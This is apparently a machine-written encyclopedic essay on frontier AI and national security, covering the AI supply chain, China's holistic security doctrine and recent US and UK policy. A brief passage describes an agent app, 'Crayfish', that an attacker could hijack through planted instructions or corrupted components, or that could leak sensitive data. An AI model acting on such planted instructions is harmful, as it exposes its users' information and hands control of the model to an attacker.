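# Frontier AI in national security strategy: developing core technology at home or relying on foreign models and hardware

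## Terms and the AI supply chain

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write software, analyse documents and use tools across many subjects. Governments want them for intelligence analysis, cyber defence, military planning and public services, and many now treat access to them as a matter of national security. Most governments cannot produce such models themselves, and in December 2026 the leading public ones come from three American companies, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with Chinese developers some months behind. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), an article from the Washington think tank Brookings, starts from the premise that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone, though several together could keep some freedom of choice. A government in that position has to decide how much of the technology to develop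 at home, how much to buy, and what to do if a foreign supplier stops selling.

A state's need for dependable AI depends on what its government counts as security. In the narrow sense, security covers military defence and intelligence, so the state needs dependable AI for a few ministries. A broad concept also includes the economy, technology, data and political order. China has the most explicit version, holistic national security, which Xi Jinping set out in 2014 and officials have since extended to some twenty areas. The glossary to the Center for Strategic Translation's *Safeguard Technological Security* (2025) explains that this concept requires officials to give non-military threats as much weight as military ones. Other governments have also broadened their concept of security, though with less doctrine. The 2025 compendium of the Oxford Semiconductor Conference describes national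 security and economic statecraft as "now inseparable". Under a broad concept, a bank's fraud detection or a hospital's records system can become a security matter, and so can the foreign model it runs on.

### Core technology

A core technology is one that a country's other capabilities depend on and that is hard to replace if a foreign supplier withholds it. Many imports are important but easy to buy elsewhere, so they are not core technologies. A leading AI chip meets both conditions, while a chatbot that a local firm has built on someone else's model usually meets neither.

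Chinese officials use the phrase "key core technologies" (关键核心技术) more loosely. According to the Center for Strategic Translation, it can cover any technology that promises strategic advantage to the state controlling it, but leaders mostly use it as a call to action on technologies that Chinese firms cannot make, or can make only with foreign parts or expertise. The phrase dates from the mid-2010s, but an older form, "core technologies in key areas", appears throughout plans from the early 2000s. In 2006 the State Council, China's cabinet, declared that in fields vital to the economy and national security "real core technologies cannot be bought". The government's remedy at the time was still to learn through trade with other countries.

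In 2016, the State Council's innovation outline called for national research and industrial capacity in high-end general-purpose chips and chipmaking equipment by 2020, and in fields such as robotics and quantum communications by 2030. Neither list mentions AI by name. A 2022 Communist Party study guide lists AI first among the frontier fields China should seize, and includes high-end chips and industrial software among the "choke point" technologies in which China must break its dependence.

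Xi's best-known statement on the subject dates from March 2013. An opinion piece in Nikkei Asia (2026) places it in a speech and translates its opening as "Only by mastering the core technology in one's own hands". However, Xi (2014), in *在中国科学院第十七次院士大会、中国工程院第十二次院士大会上的讲话*, an address to China's academies of science and engineering, recalled making a point to this effect the year before in a panel discussion with science delegates to the national political advisory body. In this restatement, Xi said that a country holding core technology in its own hands gains the initiative in competition and development, and that nothing else can fundamentally guarantee its economic and defence security. He also rejected research behind closed doors in the same passage.

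Two statements from 2016 fill this out. On 19 April Xi (2016), in *Speech at the Work Conference for Cybersecurity and Informatization*, called foreign control of core technology "our greatest hidden danger" and compared an internet company that relies on foreign components to a house on another person's foundation. The speech is more practical than its famous lines suggest. Xi named three kinds of core technology: basic and widely used technology, "trump card" technology that gives an asymmetric advantage, and disruptive technology. Xi then weighed two views, one that China should shake off foreign technology and start afresh, the other that it should innovate openly and build its own technology on what others have already achieved. Xi found some merit in each but called both "a little too absolute", and asked officials to sort technologies into four groups:

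- those China can import, provided they are "secure and controllable";
- those it can import, absorb and improve;
- those it can develop with others;
- those it must develop alone.

Xi also conceded that recent spending on core technology had not produced very clear results, and warned against pursuing absolute security regardless of cost. Xinhua's *President Xi says China faces major science, technology 'bottleneck'* (2016) reports that he told a science conference on 30 May that foreign control of core technologies in key fields "has not changed fundamentally". The 2013 diagnosis was worded almost identically.

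### The AI stack

The AI stack is the set of layers an AI service needs: chipmaking equipment, chips, data centres and power, cloud, models, data and applications. A chokepoint is a layer with so few suppliers that one state can deny it to others.

**Chipmaking equipment.** A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells machines that use it. Inside each machine, a laser hits tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second, creating a plasma that emits light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and reflect off extremely smooth mirrors, which the German company Zeiss makes. ASML and its partners took about two decades to go from early research to volume production, and a newcomer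 would have to reproduce the suppliers as well as the machine. In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government used this chokepoint by declining to renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. A few American and Japanese firms dominate the market for tools that etch, coat and inspect chips.

**Chips.** AI runs on accelerators, which are chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) built for the calculations that train and run models. The American company Nvidia leads in design. AMD and Google design competing chips, and Huawei is the main Chinese designer. Nvidia's software protects its position at least as well as its hardware does, because programmers have been writing for its CUDA platform since 2007, and moving their code to another chip takes time and often reduces performance.

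Nvidia has no chip factory. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most leading accelerators, and SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply nearly all the high-speed memory that goes beside the processor. A leading factory costs more than $20 billion. A new entrant with the money would still struggle with yield, the share of working chips on each silicon wafer, which engineers raise through years of high-volume production. *Sovereign AI*, by Singh and Sengupta (2025) of the consultancy Accenture, treats this split between American design and Asian manufacture as the main weakness in any national claim to control computing power.

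China has its own leverage further up the supply chain through rare earths, which chipmaking and many defence products require. The New Lines Institute, a Washington think tank, describes a Chinese licensing scheme that would have let Beijing decide which countries and companies receive rare earths. China suspended the scheme after talks between Presidents Xi and Trump in late 2025.

**Data centres and power.** No single company or state controls the supply of buildings, cooling and electricity, and a middle power with cheap energy can enter this layer more easily than any other. The difficulty is scale, since the power needed to train frontier models is doubling every year, according to Chatham House, the London policy institute. A country can host a very large data centre and still depend on foreign suppliers for almost everything inside it.

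**Cloud.** Cloud companies rent out computing power and the software that manages it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead outside China, and Alibaba and Huawei are strong within it. A rival needs enormous capital and must persuade customers to rebuild systems designed around another company's services. Singh and Sengupta note that the European Union relies on American providers.

**Models.** Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026). The developer also needs scarce specialists and must keep spending, because a model that equals the frontier today will otherwise trail it within months. Analysts call the gap between a model and the frontier the capability lag and usually measure it in months.

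**Data.** Developers gather most training text from the public internet, where English and other widely written languages are overrepresented. Governments have an advantage in data the internet lacks, such as health records, maps, court files and text in smaller languages. Singh and Sengupta distinguish data localisation, which requires data to be kept in the country, from data sovereignty, which also requires control over the systems that store and process it. A foreign company can comply with a localisation rule and still manage the data.

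**Applications.** This is the easiest part of the supply chain to enter, and thousands of firms sell products for tax offices, clinics and armies. Many of these products send each request to another company's model, so a ministry that buys from a local supplier may still depend on a foreign model.

The layers also depend on each other. In the planning model that Singh and Sengupta propose, a country's control over models, M, is

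M = 1 − e^(−ax) + θDC, with a ceiling of 1,

where x is spending on models, a is how productively the country spends, D and C are its data and computing capacity on a scale from 0 to 1, and θ is the strength of the link between them. If C is zero the last term vanishes, however rich the country is in data. The two authors assume this relation and do not measure it, but it fits the way developers train models.

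Governments often use "sovereign AI" to mean publicly backed capability that gives a state control over some layer of the stack. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge finds that strategies in South Korea, the United Kingdom and the European Union generally favour building the full stack domestically. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI sovereignty possible?*, conclude that this is structurally infeasible for almost any country. They recommend managed interdependence, which means accepting some foreign dependence while limiting the harm it could do. Their publisher, Brookings, lists among its donors Amazon, Google, Microsoft and TSMC, four companies that gain when states keep buying, though it says that donors do not influence its findings. The list of suppliers above still supports their conclusion. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) credits the United States and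 China with "end-to-end capability". But even they fall short, because American companies need Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, and Chinese companies cannot buy EUV machines at all.

### Training, inference and access to models

Training creates a model. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer feeds a neural network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, to reduce its mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Post-training then refines the model with selected examples and rewards for good answers. It takes less computing power than pre-training but more skilled labour.

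Inference is the use of a trained model to respond to requests. One request needs a tiny fraction of the computing power of a training run, but a government that uses AI in its tax office and border posts makes requests constantly. Newer reasoning models also work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer, so each request takes more computing power. A state therefore needs to secure inference capacity, the computing power available for running models, separately from training capacity, and may need many accelerators even if it trains no models of its own.

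Cheaper training methods help developers behind the frontier narrow the gap. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have got good results from as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation requires an existing teacher, so it can spread frontier capability but cannot by itself advance it.

A state can get someone else's model in two main ways. One is to use a hosted model, which runs on the supplier's machines and is reached over the internet, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The customer gets the strongest models without buying hardware, but the supplier or its government can end access at any moment. Two leading American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*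 (Rasser, 2026) attributes the outage to the US government.

An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download and run on their own machines. No supplier can switch off a copy that a ministry already holds, but a ministry that runs its copy in a foreign company's cloud loses much of that protection because the company can cut off its access. The ministry also needs accelerators to run the model and engineers to maintain it, and it has no right to the next version, which the developer may keep closed. Chatham House warns that middle powers may remain dependent even when the model is open. Singh and Sengupta add that updates and links to outside services can erode national control over a model.

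### Sensitivity and vulnerability

*Power and Interdependence* (1977), by the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, distinguishes two ways that dependence on a supplier can hurt a country. Sensitivity is how quickly and how badly a change abroad hurts the country before it adjusts its policies. Vulnerability is how much the country still suffers after it has adjusted as well as it can.

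Suppose two countries process welfare claims with the same hosted model, and the foreign supplier cuts off access. Processing stops in both, so they are equally sensitive to the cutoff. The first country has kept an open-weight model on its own machines as a fallback, and three days later it is processing claims again, though more slowly and with more errors. The second has no accelerators and must wait a year for them. It is far more vulnerable, although a survey a week before the cutoff would have found the same share of claims going through the model in both countries.

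A layer of the stack can also combine high sensitivity with low vulnerability, or the reverse. Losing a hosted model hurts within minutes, but a prepared user can replace much of it. A ban on new accelerators hurts hardly anyone in the first month, because the chips already in the data centre keep working. The damage builds over years as those chips age and competitors install better ones, and the remedy is to build a domestic chip industry, which takes longer than almost any government stays in office.

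## What China's holistic security concept says about AI

China's government has explained at length why it treats dependence on foreign suppliers as a matter of state. English translators call its doctrine, 总体国家安全观, "holistic," "comprehensive" or "overall" national security. Under this doctrine, officials treat AI both as a source of risk that the state must govern and as a capability that the state would be in danger without.

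### How AI joined the list

The concept grew out of a complaint Xi made to the Communist Party's Central Committee in November 2013. He said China was under pressure to defend its sovereignty and interests abroad and its political security and social stability at home, and that its security institutions could not meet the need. The remedy was a National Security Commission that would put the work under one leadership. At the commission's first meeting, on 15 April 2014, Xi set out the concept in a short formula that does not mention technology. As the website Our China Story gives it, the people's security is the goal, political security the foundation and economic security the basis. Military, cultural and social security are the guarantee, and international security is the support.

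The legislature wrote the concept into law the next year. China's 1993 National Security Law dealt mainly with the duties of the security services, especially counter-espionage. In December 2014 Li Shishi, the head of the legislature's legal affairs commission, presented a much broader draft, arguing that national security now had a wider meaning than at any time in history and that existing statutes had fallen far behind. The legislature's Standing Committee passed the new National Security Law on 1 July 2015. Its 84 articles set tasks in 11 areas, which include political, territorial, military, cultural and technological security but not AI. The law also provides for risk warnings and security reviews, and places duties on citizens and organisations.

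More laws followed. According to Tracking People's Daily's *Shen Chunyao on the Future of China's National Security Legislative System*, Shen, who later held Li's post, counted 306 Chinese laws in force, of which more than 40 concerned national security and 19 named the concept. Article 4 of the 2021 Data Security Law, for example, requires officials to uphold the concept in protecting data, and Article 5 puts the central national security leadership in charge of decisions on data security.

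AI was on the commission's agenda by 30 May 2023, when Xi chaired its first meeting after the 2022 Party congress. Xinhua's *Xi urges accelerated efforts to modernize national security system, capacity* (2023) mentions AI in half a sentence. It says the members were told to maintain political security, improve "security governance of network data and artificial intelligence", and speed up work on a system for detecting risks early. Xi also told them to prepare for "worst-case and extreme scenarios", though that instruction covered national security as a whole. The meeting came shortly after scientists and technology executives in the United States publicly warned about AI. PBS's *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* describes a tension between the government's wish to lead in AI and its fear of the social and political harm AI might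 do.

The fullest statement of the concept is *China's National Security in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from the State Council Information Office, the government's press office. It lists twenty areas of security, ending with AI and data, but does not date the additions. AI security therefore joined the list between the 2015 law and May 2025, and the commission was treating it as a field of security work by May 2023 at the latest. The white paper also contains a revised version of Xi's 2014 formula, which now includes technological security among the guarantees, between military and cultural security.

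### The people, the Party and development

China's holistic security concept treats the people's security as its purpose and political security as its foundation. The State Council Information Office includes lives, health and property in the people's security, and cites evidence ranging from food inspections to a 2024 homicide rate of 0.44 per 100,000 people. It defines the core of political security as the security of state power and the political system, which for China means above all the Communist Party's leadership and ruling status.

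The people's security and political security both seem to come first, but official writers deny that the two can conflict. A study guide from the Chinese Academy of Sciences quotes Xi as saying that the people's security is central because national security ultimately exists to protect the people's interests. He calls political security the fundamental guarantee of the people's security and of the national interest. An article from the Party journal *Qiushi*, which China Daily (2023) carries in English, describes political security, the people's security and the supremacy of national interests as "an indivisible whole".

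The argument for this has two premises. The first is that without political security, China would fall apart and nobody could protect the people. The second is that the Party, the people and the country form a single community, so their interests cannot diverge. The first is at least a claim about cause and effect that a historian could dispute with evidence. The second rests on the Party's account of its own nature, and the white paper has no rule for whose interest comes first if their interests do diverge.

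The other main rule is that the state must pursue development and security together. Officials often compare the two to the wings of a bird or the wheels of a cart. According to Huang Dahui and Wang Yuehe (2025) of Renmin University in Beijing, Chinese strategy put security first in the early decades of the People's Republic and development first after the reforms that began in the late 1970s, while the present leadership wants both at once. The Central Committee wrote the rule into the principles for the five-year plan that began in 2021.

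The rule bars a ministry from halting growth to remove every risk, since the State Council Information Office rejects both "over-securitization" and "absolute security". It also bars a ministry from pursuing growth and leaving the risks to someone else. Between those extremes, the rule offers little guidance. The office calls development the country's "primary task" and security its "top priority", so an official who has to give up some of one for the other can't tell from these labels which comes first.

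### AI as a risk and as a missing capability

AI appears in two parts of the white paper's account of what the state has done. One is a passage on emerging fields, alongside biosecurity and nuclear safety. There the State Council Information Office argues that new technologies have developed faster than the means of governing them, and describes a system for regulating and assessing AI "safety and security". The Chinese word 安全 means both, so the phrase can refer to a model that fails by accident, a hacker who attacks it, or an answer that the censors forbid.

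The other passage appears under economic development, in a paragraph on self-reliance in science and technology. It describes AI as a field in which the state must act early, and mentions it alongside core technologies where China needs breakthroughs, such as high-end chips and industrial software.

The Politburo, the Party's top policy body of about two dozen members, had dealt with AI in the same two ways a few weeks earlier. On 25 April 2025 it held its second study session on AI, after one in October 2018. As usual at these sessions, an outside expert gave a lecture, in this case Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, and Xi then spoke. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) is mostly about capability. Xi called AI a strategic technology that was leading a new industrial revolution, told officials to "face disparities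 head-on", and asked them to focus on mastering high-end chips and foundational software. The aim was to build an "autonomously controllable" system of AI hardware and software through measures including tax policy, government procurement, AI education at every level and a coordinated build-up of computing power.

In a paragraph on danger, Xi said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as unprecedented opportunity, and called for faster work on laws and for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford project's collection of comments on the session, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of the consultancy Concordia AI point out that no Chinese leader had called AI risks unprecedented before. They add that Xi named no particular technology and described no scenario. Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck instead by how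 little had changed since 2018, with no mention of large language models or of AI that might surpass people. So the leadership was more worried in 2025 than in 2018, but did not say in its published statements which risks worried it.

The argument from missing capability is easier to follow, and the white paper makes it more bluntly in Chinese than in English. The Chinese version lists among the threats to China the fact that others still control some key core technologies. The English version omits this, along with a remark in the same sentence that the economic recovery is not yet firm. The office also states the conclusion it draws from this weakness more strongly in Chinese. The Chinese reads 不发展是最大的不安全, "not developing is the greatest insecurity", while the English reads "stagnation leads to insecurity".

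If failure to develop is the greatest insecurity, and AI leads the next stage of development, then falling behind in AI is a security failure. China needs foreign chips and software to keep up, but other governments restrict their sale, and the State Council Information Office calls the right to develop one of China's red lines. By this reasoning, China must be self-reliant, able to make the essential parts itself. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, writing in the DigiChina collection, also reads Xi's call to master chips and software as a response to what the leadership probably sees as an existential threat from falling behind.

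The argument depends mostly on the premise about restrictions. A country that badly needs AI can still buy it safely if the seller is reliable. Export controls turn the need for AI into a need to produce it, and Chinese writers return to them constantly. Guancha's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with the Fudan University scholar Cai Cuihong, opens with a history of American pressure, from the first Trump administration's blacklisting of Huawei to reports that the second had considered banning Chinese models. Because the controls are real, the premise is sound for advanced chips, but it is weaker for goods that many countries sell.

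The argument also doesn't show how much China should make at home. Ben Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translates the phrase 自主可控 in Xinhua's report as "autonomously controllable". According to DigiChina's editor, it means freedom from problematic foreign dependence, which leaves room for imports that cause no problem. The white paper also commits China to opening its economy further and balancing self-reliance with cooperation. Xi drew the same distinction in 2016 when he separated technologies China should import from those it should develop alone. Under the concept, officials must end dangerous dependence, but they have to decide which dependence is dangerous and how much to give up to end it.

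Both ways of treating AI persisted in 2026. In May Yu Xiaohui, who runs the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, published an article in *Qiushi* on the frontiers of AI and the competition over it. Yu repeats Xi's view that the development of AI will decide whether China can take advantage of the present industrial revolution, and presents rapid adoption as a way of "winning strategic initiative". The article was part of a wider campaign to spread AI through industry during the 15th Five-Year Plan. Yu describes the risks more specifically than the leadership does, citing an agent application nicknamed "Crayfish" that spread around the world early in the year. The limits on what it could do on a user's behalf were unclear. It could leak sensitive information, and an attacker could take it over with planted instructions or corrupted components.

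Yu is also optimistic about catching up, writing that Chinese firms can often do so on key technologies within one or two model versions. According to the academy, the time between versions of the leading models has shrunk from months to weeks since 2024, so Yu's claim, taken literally, would put Chinese firms weeks behind. In December 2026, the best Chinese models still trailed the American ones by some months, though Yu may be right about particular techniques. But the claim concerns models, which developers can copy and improve quickly, whereas the core technologies that Xi named to the Politburo were chips and foundational software.

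### A pensions ministry and a foreign model

Suppose a Chinese ministry that pays pensions wants software to read applications and draft replies, and the strongest product is a hosted model from a foreign company. Whether to use it is a decision that affects at least seven of the twenty areas in the holistic security concept, as well as the people's security, which the concept treats as the purpose of them all.

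| Area | What is at stake | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Applicants' records leave the country with each request | Against |
| Cyberspace | An attacker could reach the ministry's files through the model | Against |
| Technology | The ministry gives a foreign supplier the work that a Chinese one needs in order to improve | Against |
| AI | The ministry cannot inspect the model, and its supplier can change it or withdraw it | Against |
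| Politics | The model may give answers about Taiwan or the Party that the Party rejects | Strongly against |
| Society | Pensions stop if access ends, and pensioners may protest | Against, unless a fallback exists |
| Economy | Staff settle claims faster and at lower cost | For |
| The people's security (purpose) | Pensioners get their money sooner, but strangers may see their records | Mixed |

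Political security carries more weight than the other rows. The State Council Information Office wants officials to plan every other kind of security from the standpoint of political security, and to stop risks in one area from turning into political ones. An interrupted software contract that leaves millions of pensioners unpaid is such a risk, because it could bring crowds to government offices. The ministry's plan therefore fails on political grounds even if the model never produces a forbidden sentence.

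China's institutions reinforce this emphasis on security. Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics* describes how the Cyberspace Administration of China, which began as a censor of online content, gained powers over security reviews of network equipment, the export of important data and online privacy. This one regulator, which answers to the Party's Central Committee as well as to the government, would therefore handle several of the objections in the table. No agency of similar weight represents users such as the pensioner who wants a quick reply.

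The rule on development still applies if a ministry refuses the foreign service. A ministry that keeps processing claims by hand avoids a risk but gives up a capability, which the white paper also treats as a danger. The obvious answer is a Chinese model on machines that the government controls, even if it makes more mistakes. A foreign open-weight model on those same machines is a harder case. The records would stay in the country and the supplier could not cut off access, but the political content of the answers and possible hidden flaws would remain concerns. Xi's 2016 category of "secure and controllable" imports might cover such a model after testing, though the holistic security concept does not settle the question.

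The result also depends on the task. A state weather institute might want the same foreign service to translate published research papers. It would send no personal records, could wait out an interruption, and would rarely translate anything political. In that case, the economic argument could outweigh the security concerns. The State Council Information Office says China's data reviews apply to activities that affect or may affect national security, not to ordinary transfers of data abroad.

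### Coordination or Party rule

Chinese officials and many Chinese scholars regard the concept as a remedy for poorly coordinated government. In *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, written for the concept's tenth anniversary, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, credits it with moving security work from fragmented to centralised and from slow to efficient. Fu Xiaoqiang (2024), a vice president of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, finds that leadership, laws, strategy and policy have steadily improved. The pensions case lends this view some support, because somebody has to consider both data security and continued access. A data regulator working alone might approve a model that keeps records safe but leaves the ministry unable to cope if access is cut off, while an industry ministry might approve one that is cheap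 and reliable but exposes the records.

Chen and Fu offer weaker evidence that the new system has worked. Chen runs one of the main agencies under it, and Fu also holds a post at a research centre named after the concept. Chen cites more than 20 new security laws and over 110 others with security provisions, but these figures measure only legislative output, and many overlapping laws can make coordination harder. Eleven years after Xi's speech, the State Council Information Office wrote in the white paper that the system for risk monitoring and early warning had only begun to take shape. It still wanted to remove obstacles between lawmaking and enforcement, and to check security policies for consistency with economic policy. In April 2025, Xi was still asking for faster work on AI laws. Wagner and Zhou doubted that his request would speed anything up, because the agencies that write the standards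 already had detailed work plans.

Analysts outside China tend to see a different purpose. Greitens (2023), a political scientist who studies Chinese security policy, places regime security at the centre of the concept, along with the leadership's belief that foreign and domestic threats feed each other. In *Strengthening National Security Has Become a Top Priority*, the economist C. H. Kwan argues that Xi's administration has made security at least as high a priority as economic development, partly to strengthen Party rule, and asks whether security and development are compatible. The Diplomat (2025) criticises the white paper, saying its sections on sovereignty, ideology and risk raise questions about freedom at home and trust in the region.

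The official texts support the ranking that these analysts describe. Chen's Chinese original calls political security "the highest national security" (最高的国家安全), the white paper calls it the lifeline, and both put it ahead of every other area. The treatment of AI is also consistent with this ranking. In May 2023 the commission mentioned AI directly after political security, and Wagner and Zhou note that China's existing AI rules deal mainly with political content, privacy and bias.

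The texts suggest that the wish for capability sets most of China's AI agenda, while Party rule is more like a limit that no AI project may cross. Xinhua's account of the 2025 study session, the leadership's most detailed public discussion of AI under the concept, does not mention political security or ideology. It covers chips, software, data, training and factories, with a paragraph on risk and another on cooperation abroad. Leaders who saw AI chiefly as a threat to their control would probably have talked about it differently. The two motives are hard to separate completely, since leaders who believe that growth keeps the Party in power will also see better chips as a political asset.

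Critics have good reason to call the mandate vague. The State Council Information Office opposes "overstretching the concept of national security", a charge Beijing often makes against foreign trade restrictions. Yet its own list covers twenty areas, from finance to the deep sea, and "adjusts dynamically" as the country develops. The white paper gives no test for deciding that a subject falls outside national security. An official could justify adopting a foreign model by citing its view that not developing is the greatest insecurity, or justify banning the same model by citing its view that political security comes first. Companies need detailed laws and regulations to know what they may sell, and in May 2025 the office said China was still trying to speed up legislation on AI.

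## How other governments decide what counts as AI security

No major government outside China has put its thinking about AI and security into one official concept, so a reader has to piece together each government's position from strategies, statutes and executive orders that sometimes conflict. These positions matter because a minister who treats an AI system as a security matter may be able to block a sale, keep test results secret or cancel a contract, while one who treats it as industrial policy is usually limited to subsidies and ordinary regulation.

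### How an issue becomes a security matter

Political scientists call this process securitisation, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde describe in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Someone with authority, usually a government, declares that something people value faces an existential threat. If an audience, such as a parliament or the voters, accepts the claim, the government can justify exceptional measures that the audience would not otherwise have tolerated, such as secrecy, emergency spending or limits on trade. If the audience rejects the claim, the government has made only a "securitising move" and the issue stays in ordinary politics.

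The theory can be applied without judging whether a threat is real, since a government can securitise an imaginary danger and a real one can go unsecuritised for years. Buzan and his co-authors generally preferred to leave issues in ordinary politics, because exceptional measures cut short the argument about costs and alternatives.

The theory's weak point is its assumption that there is an audience to persuade. Didier Bigo, a French political sociologist, argues that officials often turn an issue into a security matter through routine work, such as classifying files and building databases, without any dramatic declaration. AI policy partly supports both accounts. Heads of government make speeches about AI and national power, but agencies working in secret, with no public audience to persuade, made some of the most important American decisions of 2026.

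### The United States

On 24 October 2024, President Joe Biden issued the first full American doctrine on AI and national security, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Besides advancing American leadership, it aimed to use AI for national security and to make the technology safe, secure and trustworthy. It ran to nearly 40 pages, according to *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, a guide from CSIS, a Washington think tank. On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed a replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded Biden's memorandum and its associated guidance.

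Trump had already shifted the emphasis to technological dominance. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) opens with his statement that "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" is a national security imperative. This is an odd claim in securitisation theory because it treats a lead over other countries as the thing under threat, and a country can lose its lead and still be safe from attack. The White House also issued *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320* (July 2025) to get American AI technology, standards and governance models adopted worldwide.

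The Action Plan also treated AI models themselves as possible dangers. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, welcomed its section on federal testing of frontier models for national security risks such as cyberattacks. The plan gave much of this work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body in the Commerce Department. The law firm Steptoe notes that the plan also asked CAISI to examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and that CAISI cannot issue regulations.

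In April 2026 the developer Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with a striking ability to find and exploit flaws in software. Trump's response was Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It creates a system of review before release, which works as follows:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
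2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may ask whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

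The 30-day period comes before the release to trusted partners, so a public launch could come later. The order explicitly does not require a licence or government clearance for new models.

A model qualifies for the label only through its hacking ability, so one that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify if it were poor at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a continuing shift from AI safety, such as giving models human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from attack. Consistent with this reading, NSPM-11 defines AI security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, although it separately requires the systems that agencies adopt to be reliable and controllable.

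Commentators disagree about whether the review is really voluntary. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, as saying that a developer can decline to hand over a model but cannot see or contest the test used to label it. The label carries no penalty, and Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the order could not lawfully have required a licence because it cites no statute that would allow one.

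Events soon made the scheme look more like licensing. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) sets out the sequence. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to, and in July the news site Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad release. The Center often criticises Trump, but the centre-right Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also calls the scheme de facto involuntary licensing.

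Two cases in one month are weak evidence of a permanent system, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to agree. But they do show that the government's power comes from older laws on exports and procurement, which it can apply to a developer whether or not the NSA has labelled its model. Harvard Law Review describes the export rules as a strained fit for AI models, so the courts may limit this power.

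The body that decides has also changed. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major models before and after release. Under the June order, NIST is consulted, but an intelligence agency, the NSA, makes the decision. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) asks about reports that CAISI was told to stop publishing its test results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges the models, with no outside check for errors, and that there are no published criteria for who can be a trusted partner. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models and agencies make the final decision.

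Officials completed the framework for the review in August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that they had not published it. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not establish which models it covers or whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. By then Trump had also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on AI. According to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, the director of national intelligence leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection and competition agency.

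NSPM-11 shows that dependence on a supplier can worry a government even when it doesn't import its AI. It orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system they rely on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must buy from several vendors. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though an agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year. The Pentagon was already in dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to relax limits on certain military uses of its models. According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of that action.

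The United States therefore demands from its own companies an assurance that foreign buyers of the same products do not get. CNAS's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) argues that the American export programme offers partners "sovereign AI" but keeps the chips, models and cloud services under American control. It adds that many countries want sovereignty precisely because they fear that Washington will restrict access.

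### The United Kingdom

Britain has one of the widest published definitions of security. The UK Government's *National Security Strategy 2025* (2025) defines the interests it protects as the long-term security and the social and economic wellbeing of the British people, which covers nearly everything a government does. It says that "National security today means so much more than it used to", and gives examples that include food prices, supply chains and safety on the streets. The prime minister's foreword calls higher living standards an essential national security goal.

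For AI, the strategy proposes to build national capacity, speed up adoption in key sectors, and improve understanding of the security risks. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, was more precise about what Britain should control. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, Kendall (2026) defined AI sovereignty as reducing excessive dependence in key national priorities. She rejected going it alone and said Britain should gain leverage by becoming an "indispensable partner" in the technology that other countries use.

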